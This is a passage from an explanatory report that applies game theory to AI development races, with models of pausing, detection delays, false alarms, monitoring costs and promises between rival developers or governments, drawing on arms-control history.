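c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses if both accelerate from now on instead of holding back, and the right side is what it gains from accelerating alone for one round first. If the interim returns are a tenth of the payoffs in the running example (C = 0.4, F = 0.5, E = 0, D = 0.2) and p = 0.9, the left side is 2.8 and the right side is 0.43, so both countries hold back. As p approaches 1, the condition reduces to C > D, so countries cooperate as long as mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

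Abraham and colleagues do not vary the detection delay, but their model can include a longer one. The condition then has the same form as in the running example, with pᴸ replacing δᴸ. These are the results for the payoffs above.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Longest delay at which both hold back |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 rounds |
| 20 percent | 4 rounds |
| 50 percent | 1 round |
| 65 percent | None |

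Mutual punishment does fail close to a decisive breakthrough, as the objection says, but cooperation is still possible before then. The scope for it depends on how soon developers expect the breakthrough and how fast they can detect a breach. The RAND model keeps p, the chance of arrival, constant, though Abraham and colleagues note that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If it rises over time, a detection system that was fast enough at first can become too slow, and developers who foresee this may stop complying earlier. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that the time left to respond can shrink even while both sides pause.

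### Racing and pacing

The RAND model has only two speeds and a single moment at which the harm occurs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two profit-maximizing firms choose any development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The rate at which disaster strikes, called the hazard, rises or stays the same as the firm gets further above the threshold.

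A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β until a disaster strikes. If both pace, meaning that they advance exactly with the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no disaster. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard: the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, rising hazard. There are three cases:

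- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Racing adds more to their profits than it costs them in risk, so even if both are at the threshold, they will not pace forever.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The first case is a deadlock, since both firms prefer the race. In the second, both would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate by racing against a rival that always races. If it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it gets 0.3396. In the third case, the danger is so great that a firm does better with this temporary slowdown, even though the rival never slows down.

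As an example with annual rates, let α = 1, β = 0.95 and g = 0.5, let firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and let the hazard be constant above the threshold. The two hazard cutoffs are then 2.5 and 50 percent a year. At a hazard of 10 percent, pacing and racing are both equilibria, even though pacing is worth about 13 times a firm's current annual profit and racing about 7 times.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms can sustain permanent pacing with a grim trigger if and only if pacing gives each firm at least as high a payoff as racing. A firm that sees every change in its rival's speed at once can respond before the rival gains anything. This agrees with the running example, where a delay of zero makes δᴸ equal to 1 and compliance holds for any δ.

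Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But the firms also have to start pacing before safety has fallen too far behind. If the leader is far above the threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth during which a disaster could still happen. The model also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is, which no actual developer does. Firms that disagreed about it could each believe they were pacing and accuse the other of racing.

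### Models that rivals cannot see

In the basic model, firms see each other's progress immediately. Real developers often use their best AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only at deployment, when it also begins to affect profits and risk.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices. At g = 0.5, a 12-month lag gives it a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing once it sees the first result, but its faster work takes another L months to reach the market. Since neither firm can go faster than full speed, the rival never closes the gap if the violator keeps racing. The violator therefore keeps part of its gain even after the punishment begins, whereas in the running example discovery cuts its payoff to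 P at once.

How much lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, they cannot sustain pacing at any lag, and at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every lag. In between, there is a longest workable lag, which Fudenberg and Koh give as a formula without a worked figure. With the annual rates above, it has these values:

| Annual hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
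|---|---|
| Below 2.5 percent | None |
| 5 percent | About 7 months |
| 10 percent | About 19 months |
| 20 percent | About 40 months |
| 50 percent or more | Any lag |

These figures depend heavily on how much a lead is worth. If α and β were 0.5 and 0.45 instead of 1 and 0.95, the longest lag at a 10 percent hazard would be about 46 months. But the figures do show that how quickly firms must verify compliance depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Two firms that put the hazard at 20 percent could rely on each other's releases, while two that put it at 3 percent would need to see each other's internal models within about two months.

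Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, and they suggest embedded evaluators as one way to do this. An evaluator that reports every quarter could cut a 12-month delay in noticing a breach to about three months, but only if it is allowed to tell the rival how capable the unreleased models are.

The delay may do more harm than the model implies, because undeployed AI systems pose no danger in that model. If undeployed systems can cause a disaster, a secret race endangers everyone before the rival can respond.

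### How fast good news must travel

Developers need evidence of restraint as well as of breaches. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how quickly a firm must learn that its rival has stopped.

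In this companion model, two firms develop at full speed until they choose to stop permanently. Development can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to a disaster until its rival finds out and stops as well. If the rival takes too long to find out, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both keep developing at full speed until a disaster happens.

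In the paper's numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 units of time. If the rates are annual, that is 15 years, so even poor monitoring would be enough to rule out this equilibrium. But the example uses a hazard of 1 a year, which makes a disaster more likely than not within the first year. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, the threshold falls to 7 years.

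When news travels quickly enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the point where they should stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Faster confirmation that a rival has stopped can also make cooperation harder. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day, but each fears that the other is a type that will never stop. Either can instead keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. If confirmation takes a long time, waiting is dangerous, so a firm that is reasonably confident in its rival stops on the agreed day. If confirmation is quick, waiting carries little danger, so both are tempted to wait and neither stops.

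Using the paper's numbers, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. The firms can then coordinate on a common date if the average delay is more than about 2.3 units of time. They cannot cooperate at all if the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3. Below 0.6 they can cooperate again, because a firm that stops first can count on a willing rival to follow almost at once. The range where cooperation fails disappears if each firm thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. So, at least in this example, partial improvements in monitoring do harm only when trust is very low.

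### When an honest developer looks guilty

In the repeated games discussed so far, every breach is eventually detected and nobody is wrongly accused. Economists who study cartels have long dealt with less reliable evidence. Clarke (1983) credits George Stigler with observing that apparent cheating on a secret agreement may be only an unusual piece of data. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel that polices itself when demand is uncertain. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced too much, or only that customers bought less. The members respond to any sufficiently low price by competing for a while before cooperating again.

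In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a drop in demand. The cartel's members can work this out, but they still have to fight the price war, because if they ignored low prices, cheating would become profitable. AI developers that rely on uncertain evaluations or estimates of computing power could face the same problem. They would sometimes have to resume the race after an alarm they all believed to be false.

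The running example shows how much false alarms reduce the developers' payoffs. Each month a check reports a breach with probability d if one has occurred, and with probability f if both developers complied. After any report, both breach for a fixed number of months (a race), then return to compliance. The table uses δ = 0.9 and the shortest race that deters a breach. The last column is each developer's average payoff, with later months discounted. It would be 4 if there were no false alarms.

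| d | f | Shortest race that deters a breach | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2 months | 3.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 months | 3.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 month | 3.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 months | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | No length is enough | 2 |

Better verification helps in two ways. Fewer false alarms mean fewer unnecessary races, and a higher chance of catching real breaches allows those races to be shorter. As with fines, cooperation fails when f is too close to d. Grim trigger is a poor choice when alarms can be false. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, it would reduce the average payoff to 3.38, because the first false alarm would end cooperation permanently.

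A mistaken race is also more dangerous in AI than in an ordinary market, because firms can end a price war by raising their prices again, but developers cannot undo what they learned while racing. In the RAND model, if each round is a month and the chance of AGI is 10 percent a month, there is a 19 percent chance that AGI arrives during a mistaken two-month race and imposes the shared cost c. Milder responses, such as extra inspections or a pause in sharing research, would reduce this danger but also deter breaches less.

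Developers can instead investigate an alarm before responding, if there is time. At δ = 0.9, they can still deter a breach after adding a three-month investigation to a three-month detection delay, but the shortest race that would deter it rises from two months to six. At δ = 0.8, the longest workable delay is four months, so the same investigation would make the total delay too long. Faster detection therefore also leaves more time to check whether an alarm is true.

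## What checking costs and how long it remains sufficient

Catching breaches sooner requires paying for more inspectors, sensors and access. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much monitoring two rival governments would pay for if they agreed to pause AI development, and how long that level of monitoring would deter a secret breach.

### A pause between two countries

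In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other. During the pause, both stop making their AI models more capable but continue safety research. At a review date, each government decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret.

Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. They share control equally unless one advances and the other never responds, in which case the one that advances gets all of it. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is 10 percent if both governments pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

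| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never responds (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (P) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that discovers a breach does better to restart its own program (1.0) than to keep waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is credible.

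### How much monitoring deters, and how much both will buy

Monitoring has an intensity m, the average number of findings it would produce per month if one country were cheating. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window w, so the detection probability is d = 1 − e^(−mw). A violator caught in time gets P, because the other country restarts, and otherwise it gets T. Compliance is at least as good as breach if

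d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

With a 12-month window, this takes only 0.0319 findings per month, or one about every 31 months on average. Monitoring this slow can still deter, because a 32 percent chance of losing 2.2 offsets a gain of 0.7.

But a government that breached anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than the model assumes, would succeed 68 percent of the time.

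Monitoring at intensity m costs each country 27m, so this intensity costs each of them 0.86. Neither will pay more than it gains from cooperation, which is R − P = 1.5, so the most monitoring both will pay for is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Cooperation is possible only if that much monitoring is enough to deter a breach, which requires a window of at least 6.89 months. Mutual breach remains an equilibrium even with a window that long.

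Even if both countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to, a breach at the start of the pause would succeed about 51 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The countries can afford enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not enough to reliably stop one that cheats anyway.

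### Why the window shrinks

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. At first, diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, and the leader has that long to respond.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret program that begins later therefore starts with more computing power and takes less time to catch up, even though neither country's declared models have changed.

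| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Least monitoring that deters (findings per month) | Cost to each country | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation is possible only until month 18.9. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

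| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The pause is due to last 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a secret program could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

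In the row on safety research, the follower is assumed to match the leader's safety work, and inspectors to verify it. In the example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises R to 2.6. Breaching becomes less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The agreement lasts longer, provided that verifying the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

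Since growing computing power is what shortens the window, an agreement that also limited new chips would slow the clock.

### What the model assumes

The national payoffs are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and he also chose the monitoring cost of 27 and the branch risks himself. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dates therefore show how the inputs interact and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

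The example also assumes that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond to the leader's secret program. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The model has no false findings, so it leaves out the races they would start by mistake, which lower payoffs in repeated play when checks are imperfect.

A breach counts as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. But in the paper's simulation, a follower that breaches the pause from the start still loses the race to the final milestone, because the leader restarts on schedule. The payoffs therefore make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it before the other side caught up.

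Greater danger can make a pause more valuable while weakening the threat that enforces it. The risks in the paper's simulations are higher than in its payoff example, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 percent with a full 36-month pause. At first, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the leader's threat to be credible, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

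Monitoring may cost much less than Gan's example assumes. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. It includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as 18.9 months. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up 57 percent of the gain from cooperation on the first day. If the real share were a few percent, cost would hardly limit the agreement, though governments would still need time to respond.

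### From countries to companies

The condition for deterrence depends only on the payoffs, so it also applies to two companies, as does the limit on what each will pay.

But leading companies in one country are often more evenly matched than the model's two countries, since they can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of engineers. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either side would buy in the baseline example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

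If two rivals are equally capable, a secret advance puts one of them ahead at once. The response window then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In the example, cooperation is never possible if a six-month lead is decisive, and lasts until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is needed. Companies may have more time to respond, because customers who leave for a better model can come back when their former provider releases its own. A government that fears military defeat may have less time.

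A government can also ensure that monitoring isn't limited by what companies are willing to pay, either by funding it or by making it a condition of doing business. Two countries have no higher authority that can do this for them. The payoffs for two countries also do not apply to companies, because a company's stake is mostly profit and it bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

### When inspections expose secrets

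Gan's monitoring cost includes only the resources spent on monitoring. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections usually cost a negligible amount compared with arming, and that the real obstacle is that inspectors see more than they need to check compliance.

In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it. Inspections must have a high enough chance of catching cheating to deter the first state from arming. They must also not reveal so much that the second state would do better to use what it learned to attack or to build up its own forces. Suppose deterrence requires a 60 percent chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 40 percent chance would also show where the inspected state is weak. No inspection then meets both conditions, even though both states would gain from a deal.

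Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspections, which Britain refused partly because it did not want other countries to learn that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

In Iraq, inspectors had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that both hid his weapons programs and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and he obstructed the inspectors even after suspending the programs. American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

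The outcome was better when the parties found a less revealing check. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States originally proposed inspections anywhere at any time, which alarmed American officials too once they considered what Soviet inspectors would see. The United States later devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

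### Model weights and training methods

This conflict is more severe for some AI rules than for others. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian-run sites with no role in national security. Many AI data centers fit this description, so counting their chips should expose little. To keep exposure low, Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites.

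Rules about training are harder to check because the code, data and rewards that inspectors need to examine are themselves secret. An inspector cannot carry away a missile, but someone could copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Training methods may be even easier to leak. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, that a person could pass on the key algorithmic recipe in an hour-long call.

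Leaks would also help the follower catch up. In the simpler version of Gan's model, where research speeds stay constant, a follower that absorbs the leader's ideas 10 percent faster closes the gap about 0.6 months sooner. An inspection that leaked training methods would therefore leave the leader less time to act on its findings. The leader has more to lose from such a leak than the follower, and a company whose revenue depends on a better method might refuse the inspection even if the company was complying with the rules.

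Privacy-preserving checks could improve detection with little loss of secrecy, as the factory sensor did for missiles. Baker and colleagues point to research on zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and to confidential computing, which runs programs in sealed areas of chips. A developer might use these methods to prove that a training run stayed within the permitted computing power, or that an approved program had checked the training data, without showing anyone the model or the data.

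These tools cover only the work a developer declares, so they cannot rule out a secret data center. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the burden of proving such negative claims as a separate challenge from the conflict between checking and security. A search for hidden chips might have to include military bases, where that conflict is worst. Each side would also have to trust the checking equipment.

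Another remedy is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a developer complied, but both sides must trust that party. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq, so a third party's promise of secrecy may not be enough. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could face similar suspicion.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes research public so that no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough, according to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*. Openness removes much of the conflict, because inspectors can't steal research that is already public. But it would also make the two countries more alike, which in Gan's model usually leaves them less time to respond to a breach.

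### The breakout objection

Aschenbrenner does not think better checks can save such a treaty. He expects superintelligence to give a military advantage so large that its owner could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. If progress is fast enough, he writes, a lead of only months could be decisive. A government that broke the agreement might then win before its rival could respond, and each would fear that the other was about to break it.

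He also doubts that shared fear of the technology would help, because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its safety would also understand how much power it offered. He compares a pause in AI to nuclear disarmament. In the 1980s, the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a secret crash program could not overwhelm the other side. At zero weapons, even a small secret arsenal would be decisive. He thinks a pause in AI would be closer to total disarmament, and proposes that the United States and its allies build a lead of about two years and then offer their rivals a deal.

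Arms control history suggests that governments may also detect a breach and do little about it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* cites the Soviet SS-25 missile and Krasnoyarsk radar station as serious treaty violations that led to an intense American debate about how to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a government is similarly hesitant about an AI breach, the response window could close before it decides what to do.

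The size of the prize is the weaker part of this objection, at least in Gan's model. In the table, the value of strategic control rises while everything else in the example stays the same.

| Value of control | Detection probability that deters | Gain from cooperation | Shortest workable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 percent | 1.5 | 6.9 months |
| 10 | 54 percent | 2.4 | 8.7 months |
| 20 | 62 percent | 3.9 | 6.7 months |
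| 40 | 66 percent | 6.9 | 4.2 months |

A larger prize makes breaking the agreement more tempting, but it also gives each country more to lose in a race that has a 40 percent chance of destroying everything. Both countries will therefore pay for more monitoring, as long as their governments believe that a race is much more dangerous than a pause.

Coe and Vaynman reply more generally, proving that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however quickly that state could arm and however slowly the other could react. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. In their theory, easier breakout requires closer monitoring, and it rules out a deal only if that monitoring would expose too much.

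The speed of a decisive breakthrough is a harder problem. In Gan's example, if a two-month lead is decisive between equal rivals, an agreement can begin only if monitoring costs less than 30 percent of the baseline. Monitoring must also produce a finding and a response within two months. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that people must still decide whether an odd compute record is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and in Gan's example each month of delay before restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

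An agreement can make a breach less rewarding. Plan A would place each side's newest computers within the other's reach, so a country that broke the deal could lose the computers it needed to benefit from the breach. Starting a pause early, while a lead of a few months still matters little, would also leave more time to respond to a breach.

### What nuclear arms control supports

Nuclear negotiators also had to ask whether they could discover cheating in time. According to the Heritage Foundation, the US government told the Senate in 1978 that some cheating under a new treaty might go undetected, but that any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance would be detected early enough for a response. A 1989 American assessment that Gan cites likewise separated collecting information from judging whether cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready.

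The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) shows how much checking rivals can accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists exchanges of data, twelve types of on-site inspections and exhibitions, and continuous monitoring at plants that assembled mobile missiles, in addition to each country's own surveillance. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that the US military's Joint Staff had repeatedly judged that the remaining uncertainties had little military significance. But the United States refused to include limits on sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles, partly because it considered such limits "inherently unverifiable".

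Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. This is evidence that rivals can sometimes keep such a deal. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the superpowers were limiting large objects that took years to build, and each could respond slowly to a violation without being left defenseless, as the United States could with the Soviet SS-25 missile and Krasnoyarsk radar.

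Nuclear treaties also had fixed terms. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that the Biden administration extended New START, a later treaty with Russia, for five years in 2021, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks. In Gan's example, the response window shrinks by more than half in two years, so a five-year AI agreement would need scheduled increases in monitoring or a review at least every few months.

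## Why developers may still distrust each other when compliance is verified

Even if checks work and the developers can afford them, each developer has to decide whether to comply before it knows what its rival will decide. In an assurance game, a developer that expects its rival to breach does better to breach too. The assurance problem is that doubt alone can therefore start a race that neither wants. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that once both sides are sure of each other, a treaty between them needs no enforcement, strictly speaking, and that the hard part is "verification and assurance". Assurance requires confidence about what a developer will do next, as well as verification of what it has done.

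### How sure a developer must be

The belief threshold, p*, is the lowest probability of the other's compliance at which complying is a developer's own best choice. Suppose a regulator fines every violator it catches, so that a breach costs dF on average. If A thinks B will comply with probability p, A expects 4p from complying. From breaching it expects p(5 − dF) + (1 − p)(2 − dF), which equals 2 + 3p − dF. Complying is at least as good if

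p ≥ 2 − dF,

so p* = 2 − dF when the expected fine is between 1 and 2.

Without a regulator, neither developer faces a penalty if both breach, so A expects p(5 − dF) + 2(1 − p) from breaching, and the threshold becomes p* = 2/(1 + dF). This calculation leaves out, for now, any gain from responding to a breach.

| Expected penalty (dF) | p* with a regulator | p* when only the developers can punish |
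|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80 percent | 91 percent |
| 1.5 | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| 1.8 | 20 percent | 71 percent |
| 3 | Complies regardless | 50 percent |
| 9 | Complies regardless | 20 percent |

Raising the expected penalty from 1.2 to 1.8 greatly reduces the trust a developer needs if there is a regulator, but only slightly if there isn't. Without a regulator, the penalty applies only when one developer breaches alone, so it doesn't help a developer that fears its rival will breach.

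A choice is risk-dominant if it is the better one against a rival who is equally likely to comply or not, so compliance is risk-dominant when p* is below one half. The race model of Han and colleagues uses the same definition, and the term comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose among equilibria. In the running example, compliance is risk-dominant only if the expected penalty exceeds 1.5 with a regulator, or 3 without one.

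At an expected fine of 1.2, both developers are better off if they both comply than if they both breach. They may still settle on breach because it is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a developer that thinks the other is equally likely to comply or breach.

### Why a promise may not be enough

Promising each other to comply may do nothing to build trust between developers. Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) shows why with a stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if they hunt the stag together and 7 each if they both catch rabbits. If they choose differently, the one who catches rabbits gets 8 and the other gets 0. A hunter should therefore go after the stag only if at least 87.5 percent sure that the other will too. But a promise to hunt the stag may not provide that assurance, because even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits has reason to make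 it. That hunter gets 8 instead of 7 if the other goes after the stag.

Applied to developers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer is better off if its rival complies, whatever it plans to do itself.
2. Making a promise costs nothing, and neither does breaking one.
3. So a developer that plans to breach will promise to comply, just as an honest one will.
4. A promise that both kinds of developer would make does not help the rival tell them apart.
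5. So the rival should be no more confident than before, and if its confidence was below p*, it will breach.

With an expected fine of 1.2, for example, a developer that plans to breach gets 3.8 if its rival complies but only 0.8 if its rival also breaches, so it has an incentive to sound trustworthy.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two tests for a promise. A promise is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to keep it when they expect the listener to believe it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the running example, whether a promise passes these tests depends on the penalty and on who imposes it.

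| Penalty for a breach | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| From anyone, dF below 1 | No | No |
| From a regulator, dF between 1 and 2 | Yes | No |
| From the other developer only, dF between 1 and 3 | Yes | No |
| From the other developer only, dF above 3 | Yes | Yes |

A rule with a moderate penalty therefore gives a developer a reason to keep its promise if its rival believes it, but gives the rival no reason to believe it. In the last row, a developer that breaches alone gets less than the 2 it would get if both breached, so it has no reason to mislead its rival. Farrell and Rabin similarly argue that an invitation to fix prices would be self-signaling if punishment left a cheater sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated, and they think this may happen in practice.

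Joseph Farrell himself thought that a self-committing promise deserves belief, and his reply casts doubt on step 3. In an assurance game, a developer plans to breach only because it distrusts its rival. If it expects the rival to believe its promise and comply, it prefers to comply too, so its promise is truthful.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, explain how Aumann's worry can survive this reply. Suppose A thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that B will believe its promise and comply. That is below the 80 percent A needs at an expected fine of 1.2, so A will breach. A will still promise to comply, because the promise might persuade B to comply, which would give A 3.8 instead of 0.8. B knows this, so it has good reason to ignore the promise. Whether a promise works can therefore depend on whether both developers expect it to.

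A pledge's credibility also depends on when it is made. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) quotes Farrell as conceding that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses its move before its message. Farrell thought matters were "rather unclear" if the message comes first. By this reasoning, a pledge made before a company plans a training run deserves more weight than one made after it has decided how much testing to do.

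Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument is strong but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get the hunters to choose the stag. They point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, which would make little sense if such talk never worked. Harsanyi wrote in 1993 that Aumann's argument had convinced him to use risk dominance alone to choose among equilibria. Laboratory tests by Charness and by Clark, Kay and Sefton (*When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, 2001) give each side some support.

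Aumann's argument is stronger when developers are unsure of each other's payoffs. In an example from Baliga and Morris, two firms each receive 100 if both invest and nothing from investing alone. Investing costs the first firm 90. The second firm's cost is 90 with probability 0.8 and 110 with probability 0.2, and at 110 it never invests. The first firm therefore expects at best 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from investing, so it doesn't invest, and neither does the second firm, even if its cost is low.

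The second firm could try to solve this by announcing its cost. This works if the first firm's investment would slightly harm a high-cost second firm, because that firm then tells the truth. If the investment would slightly benefit it, a high-cost firm also claims to have low costs, and the first firm learns nothing. Baliga and Morris prove that when the listener has two options and every type of speaker wants the listener to choose the same one, talk cannot change the outcome.

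Careful and careless AI developers both gain from a rival's restraint, so a promise to comply is no evidence of which kind a developer is. In the RAND example, a developer that puts the shared harm from racing at 2 will comply only if it is at least 80 percent sure its rival will, while one that puts it at 1 breaches whatever its rival does. The more cautious developer will therefore breach if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that its rival puts the harm at 1, and the rival's assurances won't change that.

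### Shared information and common knowledge

Proof of compliance may not reassure a developer that is unsure who else has seen the proof. Information is shared when both developers have it. It is common knowledge when each also knows that the other has it, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show how much this difference can matter.

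In a version with two developers, A and B, suppose a regulator has an even chance of getting the money to run inspections. Without inspections, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, the expected fine for breaking the rules is 1.2, and each developer will comply if it is at least 80 percent sure the other will. Only A learns whether the regulator got the money. If it did, A's computer automatically emails B, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

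- If B receives no email, it is about 99 percent sure that there are no inspections, so it breaches.
- If A sends an email but gets no confirmation, either the email got lost or the reply did. The first is slightly more likely, so A puts the chance that B got the email at just under 50 percent. This is too low for A to comply.
- If B confirms but hears nothing more, it is slightly more likely that A never got the confirmation, in which case A will breach. So B breaches as well.

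The same reasoning applies however many emails arrive. After 20, both developers know that inspections are running, and each knows that the other knows, but both still breach. Few managers would follow the argument that far, but *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) shows that its conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically.

The problem depends on the penalty. At an expected fine of 1.8, A needs to be only 20 percent sure that B will comply, so a chance of nearly 50 percent is enough. In one equilibrium, A then complies whenever it knows that inspections are running, and B complies whenever it has received an email.

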